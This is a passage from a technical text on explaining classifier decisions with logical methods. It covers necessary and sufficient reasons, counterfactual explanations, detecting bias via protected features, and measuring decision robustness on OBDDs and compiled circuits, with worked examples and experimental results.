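Sufficient reasons show which features an applicant could keep to preserve a decision. The prime implicates of the complete reason show which changes would overturn it. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call these implicates the necessary reasons for the decision. Each is a disjunction of literals that are all true of the instance. Violating it means changing every feature it mentions, which always changes the decision when features are binary.

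For the applicant with all four features positive, the complete reason is WG ∨ WFE ∨ FEG. A clause follows from this formula only if it contains a literal from each of the three terms, so it must contain W or G to cover WG. If it contains W, it also covers WFE and needs only F, E or G to cover FEG, which gives W ∨ F, W ∨ E and W ∨ G. If it contains G, it also covers FEG and needs only W, F or E to cover WFE, which adds F ∨ G and E ∨ G. These are the applicant's five necessary reasons, and the table shows what happens when the features in each become negative.

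| Necessary reason | Changed applicant (W F E G) | Probability of admission |
|---|---|---|
| W ∨ F | − − + + | 0.1438 |
| W ∨ E | − + − + | 0.2933 |
| W ∨ G | − + + − | 0.0060 |
| F ∨ G | + − + − | 0.1218 |
| E ∨ G | + + − − | 0.2552 |

The classifier rejects all five changed applicants. A smaller change would not be enough, because the classifier still admits anyone who lacks only one of the four features. The table leaves out only one pair of features, F and E. An applicant who lacks both still has WG, so the classifier admits them.

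Each necessary reason contains a member of every sufficient reason, because a change that leaves some sufficient reason intact cannot alter the decision. Conversely, if a set of features includes a member of every sufficient reason, the rest of the instance contains no sufficient reason and does not fix the decision, so some change to the features in the set will overturn it. "Hitting set" is another name for the transversals described earlier. The necessary reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the necessary reasons. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, credit this duality to a 2020 paper that Ignatiev wrote with other colleagues.

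In that line of research, a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing only those features can alter the decision. Darwiche and Ji prove that contrastive explanations and necessary reasons are the same.

Darwiche and Hirth's 2020 paper used "necessary reason" differently, to mean a decision's only sufficient reason. The + − − + applicant has one necessary reason in that older sense, WG. In the 2022 sense, the same applicant has two, W and G, because losing either work experience or good grades would lead to a rejection. The applicant with every feature positive has none in the older sense and five in the newer one.

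Necessary reasons also apply to rejections. The − − − + applicant has only good grades, and the complete reason for the rejection is ¬W(¬F ∨ ¬E). Its necessary reasons are ¬W and ¬F ∨ ¬E. The classifier would therefore admit this applicant with work experience, or as a first-time applicant with a passed exam. A change derived from a necessary reason may not be feasible, however, and here only the first is, because someone who has applied before cannot become a first-time applicant.

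### Listing the shortest necessary reasons

The shortest necessary reasons require changes to the fewest features. Darwiche and Ji list them from a circuit for the complete reason that is or-decomposable, a form that one can obtain in linear time from decision trees, OBDDs and SDDs. Their method amounts to three passes over the circuit:

1. Compute the length of the shortest necessary reason at each gate. A literal has length one, an or-gate adds the lengths of its inputs, and an and-gate takes the smallest.
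2. At each and-gate, drop the inputs that are longer than the smallest.
3. List the reasons from the bottom up. An or-gate joins every reason from one input with every reason from the other, and an and-gate pools the lists of its inputs.

For the rejected − − − + applicant, the or-gate ¬F ∨ ¬E has length two and ¬W has length one. The second pass drops the or-gate, and the third returns ¬W.

The third pass never has to discard a reason it builds. The inputs of an or-gate share no features, so joining minimal reasons produces minimal reasons. An and-gate pools reasons of the same length, so none contains another. The running time is therefore at most proportional to the number of wires in the circuit times the number of shortest necessary reasons.

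Sufficient reasons are joined at and-gates, whose inputs may share features in these circuits. This causes the problem with adding lengths described earlier. If the complete reason were an and-decomposable circuit, the same algorithm with the roles of and-gates and or-gates swapped would list the shortest sufficient reasons.

A decision tree's decision has at most as many necessary reasons as the tree has leaves for other classes, but the number of shortest sufficient reasons can be exponential. Darwiche and Ji search for the shortest sufficient reasons in order of length, starting from zero. At an and-gate, the search takes each partial reason from one input and looks only for completions that stay within the current length.

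They tested both algorithms on 13,963 decisions, with a limit of 60 seconds for each. Ten of the classifiers were decision trees learned from public data, and the other five were decision graphs compiled from Bayesian networks. The table gives averages per decision for five of the fifteen classifiers.

| Classifier | Nodes | Shortest sufficient reasons | Time | Shortest necessary reasons | Time |
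|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gisette (tree) | 231 | 95.5 | 0.055 s | 7.4 | 0.0004 s |
| ohscal (tree) | 1,761 | 86.2 | 0.302 s | 23.7 | 0.0006 s |
| mnist-784 (tree) | 4,365 | 5.5 | 0.024 s | 11.5 | 0.0008 s |
| mooring (graph) | 14,468 | 20.9 | 3.995 s | 16.2 | 0.019 s |
| math-skills (graph) | 3,693,629 | 7.6 | 0.026 s | 3.4 | 0.029 s |

The algorithm for shortest necessary reasons finished on every decision. The one for shortest sufficient reasons timed out on 37, or about 0.3 per cent, so a problem that is hard in the worst case was usually manageable here. Listing all the reasons led to 2,222 timeouts for sufficient reasons and 19 for necessary ones. The average times reported for shortest sufficient reasons are somewhat low, because they exclude decisions on which listing all sufficient reasons timed out.

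### Features with more than two values

A binary feature can change in only one way, but a feature with three or more values can change in several. For such features, a necessary reason guarantees only that some way of violating it changes the decision. In one of Darwiche and Ji's examples, a classifier rejects an applicant who has a medium grade point average, scored below 1450 on the SAT admissions test, and failed both an essay and an interview. One necessary reason is "medium grades or failed essay". Passing the essay and raising the grades to high reverses the decision. Passing the essay while the grades drop to low also violates the reason, but the classifier still rejects the applicant. The grounds for the rejection are different, because the old and new applications share only the test score and the failed interview, which do not guarantee a rejection by themselves.

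Numeric features make this weakness worse. The decision tree over age and body mass index classifies a 42-year-old with an index of 28 as "yes", and the complete reason merely repeats the patient's two intervals. The necessary reasons are therefore "age at least 40" and "index from 27 up to 30". Neither condition is much use, because a 30-year-old with the same index also gets a "yes", as does a 42-year-old with an index of 35.

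The general reason gives better thresholds because its literals can be sets of values. On an or-decomposable circuit, one computes it in linear time by deleting every literal that is false of the instance and leaving the others unchanged, without narrowing them to the instance's own values. In the tree's or-decomposable formula for "yes", given earlier, this deletes "index at least 30" and "age under 40" and leaves

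(age at least 18) ∧ (age under 18 or at least 40 ∨ index at least 27) ∧ (index at least 25).

This is the general reason from the previous section in another form. The first and last conditions contain the thresholds that matter for this patient. The decision becomes "no" if the age is under 18 and the index is unchanged, or if the index is below 25 and the age is unchanged.

Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, define two kinds of explanation that use such sets of values. A general sufficient reason is a weakest conjunction of literals that is true of the instance and guarantees the decision. The patient has two, "age at least 18 and index at least 27" and "age at least 40 and index at least 25". A general necessary reason is a strongest disjunction of literals, each true of the instance, such that every way of violating it changes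 the decision if the other features stay the same. Both definitions also exclude a candidate if another uses a proper subset of its features. Ji and Darwiche prove that the general sufficient reasons are the prime implicants of the general reason that pass this test, and the general necessary reasons are its prime implicates that pass it.

Every violation of a general necessary reason overturns the decision. An instance satisfies the general reason exactly when it is in the class and resetting any of its features to their values in the original instance keeps it there. If a violation left the decision unchanged, the new instance would not satisfy the general reason, because it would violate a clause that the general reason implies. It would still be in the class, so resetting some of the changed features would have to take it out. Changing only the remaining features would then overturn the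 decision, and the general reason would have a prime implicate that mentions only those features. This contradicts the requirement that a general necessary reason mention a minimal set of features.

The same requirement discards some useful information. The patient's general reason has a third prime implicate, "age at least 40 or index at least 27", which the requirement excludes because a large enough change in age can change the decision by itself. The tree classifies a 30-year-old with an index of 26 as "no", although either change alone would have left the 42-year-old with a "yes". Neither general necessary reason covers this combination of two moderate changes. Ji and Darwiche acknowledge that the general reason can contain more information than its general necessary reasons combined.

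They also show that ordinary reasons can fail to distinguish classifiers that behave quite differently. Two classifiers both judge a patient, Susan, to be susceptible to a disease. She is over 55 and overweight, and has blood type A. The ordinary sufficient and necessary reasons are identical for the two classifiers, and one of the necessary reasons is "overweight or blood type A". There are six ways to violate it, since weight can become under or normal and blood type can become B, AB or O. The general necessary reasons reveal which of the six work:

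| Classifier | Changes to weight and blood type that reverse the decision |
|---|---|
| First | normal and AB; normal and O; under and O |
| Second | under and B; under and AB |

No change on one list appears on the other, so advice based on one classifier would be wrong for the other.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that a method whose explanations use only the instance's own values cannot both return an explanation for every decision and guarantee that every change to the listed features alters the decision. Their example is a classifier that recommends an outing with a friend: the beach on hot days, the mountains on mild days if the friend likes climbing and on freezing days if the friend likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it recommends the cinema. The recommendation stays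 the same if the day becomes mild, if the friend prefers climbing, or if the day becomes mild and the friend prefers skiing. There is therefore no set of features for which every change alters the recommendation.

General necessary reasons avoid this result because they are not restricted to single values. In the outing example they are "not hot" and "not skiing", and violating either one changes the recommendation. Amgoud and Cooper dismiss reasons that guarantee only some unspecified change as "of no use to a human user". That seems too harsh for features with an obvious order, such as grades, where an applicant can guess which direction helps, but it is fair for an unordered feature like blood type.

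### Why type 2 and not type 0?

When a classifier has more than two classes, overturning a decision may not lead to the desired class. Darwiche gives the example of a bank that can approve a large loan, approve a small loan or decline. An applicant approved for a small loan who changes something to get a different decision might be declined. Merging all classes except the desired one solves this problem. If the bank's classifier had only the classes "large loan" and "small loan or declined", any change of decision would give this applicant the large loan.

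Zhang and Darwiche apply this to the small diagnostic classifier mentioned earlier, which distinguishes disease types 0, 1 and 2. Its features are a CT scan, which is positive or negative, and heart rate and blood pressure, which are each low, normal or high. The classifier assigns type 2 to a patient with high blood pressure, a positive scan and a normal heart rate. The complete reason is "blood pressure is high, and heart rate is normal or the scan is positive". The general reason is weaker:

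(blood pressure low or high) ∧ [(heart rate normal or high) ∨ (scan positive ∧ blood pressure high)].

The decision has two general necessary reasons, "blood pressure is low or high" and "the scan is positive, or heart rate is normal or high". The patient would therefore stop being a type 2 case if their blood pressure were normal, or if the scan were negative and their heart rate low. These conditions explain why the patient is classified as type 2, but they don't determine which type the patient would have instead.

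For "why type 2 and not type 0?", one merges types 1 and 2 into the class "not type 0" and explains why the patient belongs to it. The general reason for this decision has three prime implicates, and all of them are general necessary reasons:

- the scan is positive, or heart rate is normal or high;
- blood pressure is high, or heart rate is normal or high;
- blood pressure is low or high, or the scan is positive.

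The patient is not a type 0 case because all three conditions hold, and violating any one of them would lead to type 0. Each violation requires changes to two features:

| Change | New diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Scan negative, heart rate low | type 0 |
| Blood pressure low or normal, heart rate low | type 0 |
| Blood pressure normal, scan negative | type 0 |
| Blood pressure normal only | type 1 |

The last row follows from combining the two analyses. Normal blood pressure rules out type 2, but a patient with a positive scan and a normal heart rate still satisfies all three conditions for "not type 0", which leaves only type 1. A doctor who wanted to know how close this patient was to type 0 would be misled by the explanation for type 2 alone, because it includes a single change that leads to type 1 instead.

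### Which other features have to stay the same

A general necessary reason gives all the values that would change the decision, assuming every other feature stays the same. In practice, other features may change too. Ignatiev and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation that also covers this case. It specifies which features change, their new values, and which features must keep their old values. The remaining features can take any values without affecting the new decision.

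The method first finds a contrastive explanation and a changed instance that gets a different decision. It then computes a sufficient reason for the new decision. This sufficient reason contains every changed feature. If it left one out, that feature could have kept its old value and the decision would still have changed, so the set of changes would not have been minimal. The other features in the sufficient reason are the ones that have to keep their original values.

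The rejected − − − + applicant would be admitted with work experience, and the sufficient reason would then be WG. The explanation is therefore "get work experience and keep the good grades", and it holds regardless of the exam and of whether this is a first application. The other necessary reason leads to the − + + + applicant, whose sufficient reason is FEG. Here too the grades have to stay good, while work experience can vary.

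Ignatiev and colleagues compare these explanations with a philosophical account of counterfactuals that goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On that account, "if A were true, the decision would be different" holds when the decision is different in all the closest situations in which A is true. For a classifier, this means listing every instance that gets a different decision with the fewest changed features. For the applicant with every feature positive, these are the five rejected applicants in the first table of this section. The list can become very long when there are more features and values.

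The experiments cover 3,755 decisions on 21 public data sets and use solvers instead of compiled circuits. For ensembles of decision trees, listing all the closest instances exceeded the five-minute limit on 428 decisions, and one completed list had 17,697 entries. The solvers found three-part explanations for every decision, taking 2.1 seconds on average for the tree ensembles and 0.3 seconds for small neural networks. The explanations changed about two features on average.

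The results also show that DiCE, a popular tool that returns a single altered instance with a different decision, sometimes changes features unnecessarily. Ignatiev and colleagues computed a sufficient reason for each altered instance. For 22.6 per cent of the instances from tree ensembles and 9.2 per cent of those from neural networks, this reason omitted at least one changed feature, so changing that feature was unnecessary. But DiCE was faster on the tree ensembles, at about half a second per decision.

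The three-part explanations left an average of 58 per cent of features free to take any value for the tree ensembles, but only 17 per cent for the neural networks. In about a fifth of the neural network cases, no feature was free, so the explanation covered only one altered instance. Choosing new values further from the boundary between the classes raised the neural networks' average to 22 per cent and roughly halved the share of explanations with no free feature.

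## Detecting biased decisions and biased classifiers

Some features, such as gender or ethnicity, should not affect a decision. Darwiche and Hirth call these protected features. They define a decision as biased if changing only protected features can change it, and a classifier as biased if it makes at least one biased decision. A biased decision can favour a person or disadvantage them.

Their main example is a new admissions classifier, which adds a protected feature R, "comes from a rich hometown", to the four features used so far. Its class formula for admission is

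E(F(G ∨ W) ∨ ¬FR) ∨ GWR.

Among applicants who passed the exam, first-time applicants also need good grades or work experience, and repeat applicants need a rich hometown. Applicants who failed the exam need good grades, work experience and a rich hometown. The classifier admits all three applicants in the table.

| Applicant | W F E G R | Sufficient reasons | Decision if R changes |
|---|---|---|---|
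| Scott | + − + + + | EGR, EWR, E¬FR, GWR | reject |
| Robin | + + + + + | EFG, EFW, EGR, EWR, GWR | admit |
| April | + + + + − | EFG, EFW | admit |

The decision on Scott is biased, and those on Robin and April are not.

### What sufficient reasons reveal about bias

A decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. If a sufficient reason, such as Robin's EFG, contains no protected feature, then changing protected features leaves that reason intact, so the decision stays the same and is unbiased.

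Suppose that every sufficient reason contains a protected feature, as with Scott. If the unprotected part of the instance fixed the decision, one could drop literals from it until dropping any more would leave the decision open. The remaining literals would be a sufficient reason without a protected feature, which contradicts the assumption. The unprotected part therefore does not fix the decision, so some instance with the same unprotected values gets a different decision.

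A decision can be biased even if its sufficient reasons don't all contain the same protected feature. Another of Darwiche and Hirth's classifiers admits applicants who have good grades (G) and either passed the exam, are male (M) or come from a rich hometown (R). Bob failed the exam but meets the other three conditions, so his sufficient reasons are GM and GR. He would still get in if only his gender or only his hometown were different, but not if both were. A check that changes one protected feature at a time would miss this bias.

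A classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. One direction follows from the previous result, since every decision has at least one sufficient reason and all the reasons for a biased decision contain a protected feature.

For the other direction, suppose a sufficient reason contains at least one protected feature. Sufficient reasons are minimal, so the literals that remain after removing the protected ones no longer fix the decision, and some instance satisfies them but gets a different decision. Giving this instance the protected values from the original reason makes it satisfy the whole reason, so it gets the original decision. The two versions of the instance differ only in protected features, so the classifier is biased.

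Robin's admission is unbiased, but one of the reasons for it, EGR, proves that the classifier is biased. Without R, the remaining conditions, EG, are not sufficient for admission. The classifier rejects a repeat applicant who passed the exam and has good grades but has no work experience and does not come from a rich hometown. It would admit the same applicant if they came from a rich hometown.

A classifier can be biased even when the reasons for one of its decisions include no protected features. For example, neither of the two reasons for April's admission includes the protected feature R, although the classifier that admitted her is biased.

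### Testing a decision in linear time

A reason circuit makes it possible to test a decision for bias without listing its sufficient reasons. The test replaces every unprotected literal in the circuit with "true" and checks whether the result always holds. As in the earlier test of whether part of an instance fixes the decision, this takes a single evaluation, with the protected literals set to "false". The decision is unbiased if the output is true and biased if it is false.

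Scott's complete reason is R(EG ∨ EW ∨ E¬F ∨ GW). Replacing the unprotected literals with true reduces this to R, which is false for applicants from other hometowns. Robin's complete reason is EFG ∨ EFW ∨ R(EG ∨ EW ∨ GW). The same replacement turns this into true ∨ true ∨ R, which always holds.

On an OBDD, one can also check a decision for bias without the reason circuit, by fixing the unprotected features to the applicant's values and seeing whether both answers are still reachable. Checking the whole classifier is just as easy. If all identical parts of the OBDD are shared and all redundant tests are deleted, a feature appears in it only if some decision depends on that feature. The classifier is then biased exactly when a protected feature appears.

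An auditor may also want to know who receives the biased decisions. Darwiche and Marquis identify them with universal quantification. For the classifier above, ∀R gives EF(G ∨ W), which describes the applicants admitted whatever their hometown. The biased admissions are those that satisfy the class formula but not this one:

R(E¬F ∨ ¬EGW).

The classifier admits twelve instances, and six of those decisions are biased. Each of the six has a counterpart without a rich hometown that the classifier rejects, so six of the twenty rejections are biased too. The bias affects repeat applicants who passed the exam, and applicants who failed it but have good grades and work experience.

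### Fairness through unawareness

Under an older criterion, fairness through unawareness, an algorithm is fair if it does not explicitly use protected features. But a feature can appear in a classifier without affecting its decisions. *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Ignatiev, Cooper et al., 2020) therefore restates the criterion to require that two instances with the same unprotected features always get the same class. A classifier meets this condition exactly when it is unbiased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense.

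Ignatiev and colleagues distinguish two standards of fairness for a single decision. A decision is existentially fair if at least one of its sufficient reasons contains no protected features, and universally fair if all of them contain none. Existential fairness is the same as the absence of decision bias. Robin's admission is only existentially fair, while April's meets both standards.

One example of the difference is a bank that refuses a loan to anyone who is unemployed or a woman. An unemployed woman asks whether the bank refused her because of her gender. The bank can reply that it would have refused an unemployed man as well. She can reply that the bank would have refused her even if she had a job, because she is a woman.

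Both replies are true. Under Darwiche and Hirth's definitions, the decision is unbiased but the classifier is biased, which seems reasonable. This applicant would still be denied the loan if the bank ignored her gender, but the bank should change its rule anyway. An auditor who looked only for biased decisions among the bank's unemployed customers would miss the problem.

Universal fairness also seems harder to check. One counterexample, an instance with different protected features and a different class, can refute the claim that a decision is existentially fair. Ignatiev and colleagues know of no similarly short proof for universal fairness. Checking that all of a classifier's decisions are universally fair may be easier than checking a single decision, because one pair of instances can refute the general claim.

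### Results on real data

Darwiche and Hirth apply their test only to invented classifiers. Ignatiev and colleagues tested classifiers trained on real data, but with a solver instead of a compiled circuit. They trained boosted trees with 50 decision trees of depth 3 per class, whose scores are added up. The solver searched for two inputs that differ only in one protected feature and get different classes. Checking one feature at a time is enough when testing a whole classifier, because if changing several features in turn alters the decision, at least one of those single changes must have altered it.

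The data sets concern reoffending (Compas), incomes above $50,000 (Adult), credit risk (German) and a promotion exam for firefighters (Ricci). For each data set, the researchers trained ten models and tested each model once per protected feature.

| Data set | Binary features | Tests | Tests that found no bias | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 46 | 60 | 2 | 0.56 s | 3.37 s |
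| Adult | 65 | 20 | 0 | 12.2 s | 63.8 s |
| German | 1,073 | 20 | 0 | 87.1 s | 1,062 s |
| Ricci | 235 | 10 | 0 | 0.36 s | 0.43 s |

The solver found bias in 108 of 110 tests, but a single pair of conceivable inputs is enough for a positive result, however rare such people are. The test also allows impossible inputs, such as a person recorded under two mutually exclusive racial categories, so some pairs may not describe real people. The results show that training seldom produces a model that ignores a protected feature on every input, but they do not measure how many people receive biased decisions.

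Ignatiev and colleagues also checked the training data. They call a data set biased if it contains two examples with the same unprotected features, different protected features and different classes. Any classifier that fits such data perfectly must be biased. The Compas and Adult data are biased in this sense, while the German and Ricci data are not.

The bias in the Ricci models was avoidable. The researchers found a pair of rules that classifies the Ricci data perfectly without using race, though it has 68 literals. Another set, with four rules and only seven literals, is 97.5 per cent accurate. On the Compas data, no classifier that ignores the protected features can exceed 69.73 per cent accuracy, and a short set of rules reaches 66.32 per cent.

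The criterion for data sets has an acknowledged loophole. If a bank's data include each client's account number as an unprotected feature, no two clients match on all unprotected features, so the data can never count as biased.

### Proxies and impossible changes

The most common objection to fairness through unawareness also applies to Darwiche and Hirth's definition. A classifier can discriminate through a proxy, an unprotected feature that reveals a protected one. Suppose the admissions office replaces R with "attended a private school", and the applicants who attended one are exactly those from rich hometowns. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, yet the new classifier passes the test. Any classifier passes if the protected feature is not one of its inputs.

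*Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) states that unawareness prevents direct bias but not indirect bias. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) reports that race-blind practices in education, housing, credit and criminal justice have a documented record of discrimination. Ignatiev and colleagues left detecting proxies to future work.

An auditor can partly answer the objection by protecting the proxies as well, and Darwiche and Hirth include zip codes in their examples of protected features. This requires knowing which features are proxies, and the auditor can end up protecting too many. Cooper and Bousdira (2026) note in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* that only employed people can be on maternity leave. Maternity leave is a protected feature, but its link to employment status is no reason to protect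 employment status too.

Their paper also addresses another weakness. Changing a protected feature while holding everything else fixed may produce an impossible person. In one example, the law allows only women to take three months of parental leave, and a company gives a bonus only to men. No possible man has the same unprotected features as a woman who has taken this leave, so if the test considers only possible people, it cannot show that the decision on her is biased.

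Allowing impossible people can also give the wrong answer. Cooper and Bousdira describe an adoption agency that records three facts: whether the child is of the same race as the first parent (s₁), whether the child is of the same race as the second (s₂), and whether the parents are of the same race as each other (s). Only s is protected. The agency approves an adoption if

s₁s₂ ∨ ¬s₁¬s₂s.

If any two of the three facts are true, so is the third. In every case that can occur, the rule is therefore equivalent to s, and the agency approves a couple exactly when both partners are of the same race. The decision still looks unbiased when all three people are of the same race, because s₁s₂ then appears to be a sufficient reason without a protected feature.

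Cooper and Bousdira propose judging a decision by its explanations over possible instances only. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same instances and more, and call the decision fair if one of the remaining explanations contains no protected feature. In the adoption case, s covers every same-race couple, while s₁s₂ covers only those whose child is also of their race. They therefore discard s₁s₂ and call the decision unfair. The bonus decision is also unfair because its only explanation is that the employee is a woman.

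This definition can expose some proxies if the protected feature is in the model of the domain and an exact rule links it to the other features. It misses ordinary correlations, such as that between hometown and schooling. It is also harder to check. One call to a SAT solver can decide whether two possible instances with the same unprotected features ever get different classes, but the known upper bounds on complexity are far higher for the new definition, and Cooper and Bousdira acknowledge that this makes it difficult to apply. If no rule links protected to unprotected features, the two criteria agree for whole classifiers, so the solver call is enough.

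### Individual, counterfactual and group fairness

Unawareness is one of several competing fairness criteria. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) lists it alongside individual fairness, group fairness and subgroup fairness, which concerns combinations of protected features. The main alternatives to unawareness make different comparisons, and each needs information that a class formula does not contain.

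| Criterion | Comparison | Further information needed |
|---|---|---|
| No decision bias | the same person with only protected features changed | none |
| Individual fairness | similar people | a measure of similarity |
| Counterfactual fairness | the same person, had the protected feature and its effects been different | a causal model |
| Group fairness | rates of decisions in different groups | the make-up of the population |

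The absence of bias is a narrow form of individual fairness in which two people count as similar only if all their unprotected features are identical. A classifier that is unbiased in this sense can still treat two applicants very differently because of a trivial difference in their grades.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed, does not hold the other features fixed. *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (2023) gives the condition, which in slightly simplified notation is

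Pr(Y<sub>A←a</sub> = y | A = a, X = x) = Pr(Y<sub>A←a′</sub> = y | A = a, X = x).

Here A is the protected feature, X is the other features, and Y<sub>A←a′</sub> is the decision the person would have received if A had been a′. Suppose a university admits everyone with work experience and nobody else. Its decisions are unbiased by Darwiche and Hirth's definition. But if growing up in a rich hometown helps people find work, some admitted applicants would have lacked experience had they grown up elsewhere, so the condition fails.

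Cooper and Bousdira give a version without probabilities, in which a classifier may depend only on features that no protected feature influences, directly or indirectly. They note that some influences may be acceptable and leave experts in each field to decide which.

A classifier can satisfy group fairness while making biased decisions, or violate it without making any. Demographic parity, the simplest form of group fairness, requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. For example, a classifier might admit applicants from rich hometowns only if they have good grades, and other applicants only if they do not. If half of each group has good grades, this classifier admits half of each group and satisfies parity, although every decision is biased. A classifier that admits exactly the applicants with good grades makes no biased decisions. But if 80 per cent of applicants from rich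 hometowns and 40 per cent of the others have good grades, it admits the two groups at those rates and violates parity.

Logical methods can also check group criteria if they include the population. *Justicia*, a verification framework, uses stochastic satisfiability, which determines how likely a formula is to be true when some of its variables are random. Its result for a classifier can therefore change when the population changes, whereas the result of Darwiche and Hirth's method depends only on the class formula and the choice of protected features.

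## Measuring how many changes a decision withstands

The robustness of a decision is the smallest number of features whose values must change to reverse it, which is the length of the decision's shortest necessary reason. Shih, Choi and Darwiche defined this measure for compiled classifiers in *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018). The decision to admit the university applicant with all four features positive has robustness 2. The classifier still admits anyone who lacks only one feature, but it rejects an applicant who lacks both work experience and good grades. The decision to admit the + − − + applicant has robustness 1, because losing either positive feature leads to a rejection.

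A high probability does not imply high robustness. The classifier gives the + + − + applicant a 0.9890 probability of admission and the + + + − applicant a probability of 0.5642. It would reject either applicant if they had no work experience, so both decisions have robustness 1.

Darwiche reports that computing the robustness of a decision is coNP-complete for classifiers in general. One instance that is at most k changes away and gets a different decision is enough to refute the claim that a decision withstands k changes, but there may be no comparably short proof that the claim is true. On an OBDD, however, computing robustness takes linear time.

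### The cheapest path through an OBDD

Changing a decision means reaching the other terminal node of the diagram. For an admitted applicant, let r(N) be the smallest number of changes needed to get from node N to "reject". It is 0 at the "reject" terminal and infinite at the "admit" terminal. At a node that tests a feature, one can either follow the applicant's own value at no cost or depart from it at a cost of one:

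r(N) = min(r(child on the applicant's branch), 1 + r(other child)).

Here is the calculation on the five-node admissions OBDD for the applicant with every feature positive, from the bottom up:

| Node | Cost of following the applicant | Cost of departing | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | ∞ | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| G, if W is positive | ∞ | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| G, if W is negative | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
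| W (root) | 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 |

The result at the root is 2, and the ties in the table show that several pairs of changes overturn the decision. Changing W together with G, F or E overturns it, as does changing G together with F or E. These are the same five pairs as in the applicant's necessary reasons.

The calculation is correct because no path through an OBDD tests a feature twice, so the changes along a path cannot conflict. For a rejected applicant, the two terminals swap values. If a feature has more than two values, every branch except the applicant's own adds one to the number of changes.

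The same idea works on any and-decomposable circuit for the rejected class. A literal costs 0 if it is true of the applicant and 1 if it is false, an and-gate adds the costs of its inputs, and an or-gate takes the smallest. In the formula for rejection,

¬W¬F ∨ ¬W¬E ∨ ¬W¬G ∨ ¬F¬G ∨ ¬E¬G,

every term costs 2 for the applicant with all features positive. For the + − − + applicant, ¬W¬F costs only 1, because ¬F is already true.

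### Finding all the shortest changes

Ji and Darwiche compute robustness from the complete reason instead. They prove that robustness equals the length of the shortest necessary reason, even when features have more than two values. If the complete reason is represented as an or-decomposable circuit, a single pass through the circuit computes this length. The method therefore also works for random forests compiled into weak test-once decision graphs.

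With non-binary features, one also has to find the right new values. Ji and Darwiche's algorithm for finding all the shortest changes has three steps:

1. Compute the robustness from the complete reason, and record which sets of features the shortest necessary reasons mention.
2. Write the general reason as a conjunction of clauses, keeping only the clauses whose features all belong to one of these sets.
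3. Combine clauses that mention the same features until no stronger clause results, and delete any clause that a stronger one makes redundant.

The clauses that remain are the shortest general necessary reasons, and together they cover every change of minimum size.

Susan, the patient whom two classifiers judge susceptible to a disease, provides an example. Under the first classifier, the decision has robustness 1, because it depends on her being at least 55. Since nobody gets younger, suppose we hold her age fixed. The complete reason is then "overweight or blood type A", so the robustness rises to 2. The general reason has two clauses:

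- blood type is A, B or AB, or weight is over or normal;
- blood type is A or B, or weight is over or under.

The third step, resolution, combines two clauses. For one feature, it keeps only the values that both clauses allow, and for every other feature it pools their values. Resolving on weight leaves "over" as the only shared value, which gives "blood type is A, B or AB, or weight is over". This new clause is stronger than the first clause and replaces it. Resolving on blood type adds nothing. The ways of violating either of the two remaining clauses are exactly the three changes listed earlier for the first classifier.

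The second step can safely discard longer clauses because a clause produced by resolution contains every feature of the two it came from. Resolution therefore never produces a short clause from long ones. Discarding the longer clauses saves much of the work, because the general reason can contain many clauses that do not affect the shortest changes.

### A guarantee that others can check

If a decision has robustness r, every instance that differs from the original in at most r − 1 features gets the same decision. For a black-and-white image of 256 pixels, calculating a robustness of 4 certifies the decision for 2,796,417 images without running the classifier on any of them. An attack that searches for a small change that alters the decision can only give an upper bound on robustness, because it may miss a smaller change.

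Running the original classifier on an instance with r changes can confirm that r changes are enough to alter the decision. Confirming that fewer are not enough requires checking the numbers on the circuit. In an OBDD, it suffices to verify that the terminals have the right values and that each node's number is no greater than either of the two values it was chosen from. A short program can do this, so one need not trust the software that produced the numbers.

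The second check assumes that the circuit makes the same decisions as the classifier. The certificate holds for the circuit but may fail for the deployed model if the compiler contains an error, or if the compiled network uses step functions in place of the smooth ones it was trained with. Running the circuit and the model on a sample of instances can expose a disagreement but cannot rule one out.

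The certificate also does not show whether the decision is right. A classifier that admits everyone has infinite robustness, and a rejected applicant would usually prefer a less robust decision.

### The robustness of a whole classifier

Model robustness is the average robustness of a classifier's decisions over all possible instances. Darwiche reports that computing it is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as counting the instances that satisfy an arbitrary formula. On a tractable circuit, one can compute it with a sequence of operations that each take polynomial time, but the whole sequence is not guaranteed to take polynomial time because the circuit may grow at every step.

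One such sequence uses universal quantification. For the admissions formula, ∀W gives FEG, which describes the applicants whom the classifier admits with or without work experience. ∀G gives WFE, while ∀F and ∀E both give WG. An applicant whose admission withstands any single change must satisfy all four results. Their conjunction is WFEG, so only the applicant with every feature positive qualifies. Repeating the step on WFEG leaves no applicants, so no admission has robustness 3.

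The total robustness is the sum of the instance counts after each step. Six admissions have robustness of at least 1 and one has robustness of at least 2, for a sum of 7. For rejections, the counts are 10 and 3, for a sum of 13. Dividing the total of 20 by the 16 instances gives a model robustness of 1.25. Of the three rejected applicants with robustness 2, one has no positive features, one has only a first application, and one has only a passed exam.

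*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) applies the measure to two small convolutional networks that distinguish the handwritten digits 1 and 2 in images of 16 × 16 black or white pixels. The networks, both compiled into SDDs, have the same architecture and differ only in the random seed used for training.

| | Net 1 | Net 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
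| Edges in the SDD | 3,653 | 440 |
| Average robustness, all 2²⁵⁶ images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Maximum robustness | 27 | 13 |

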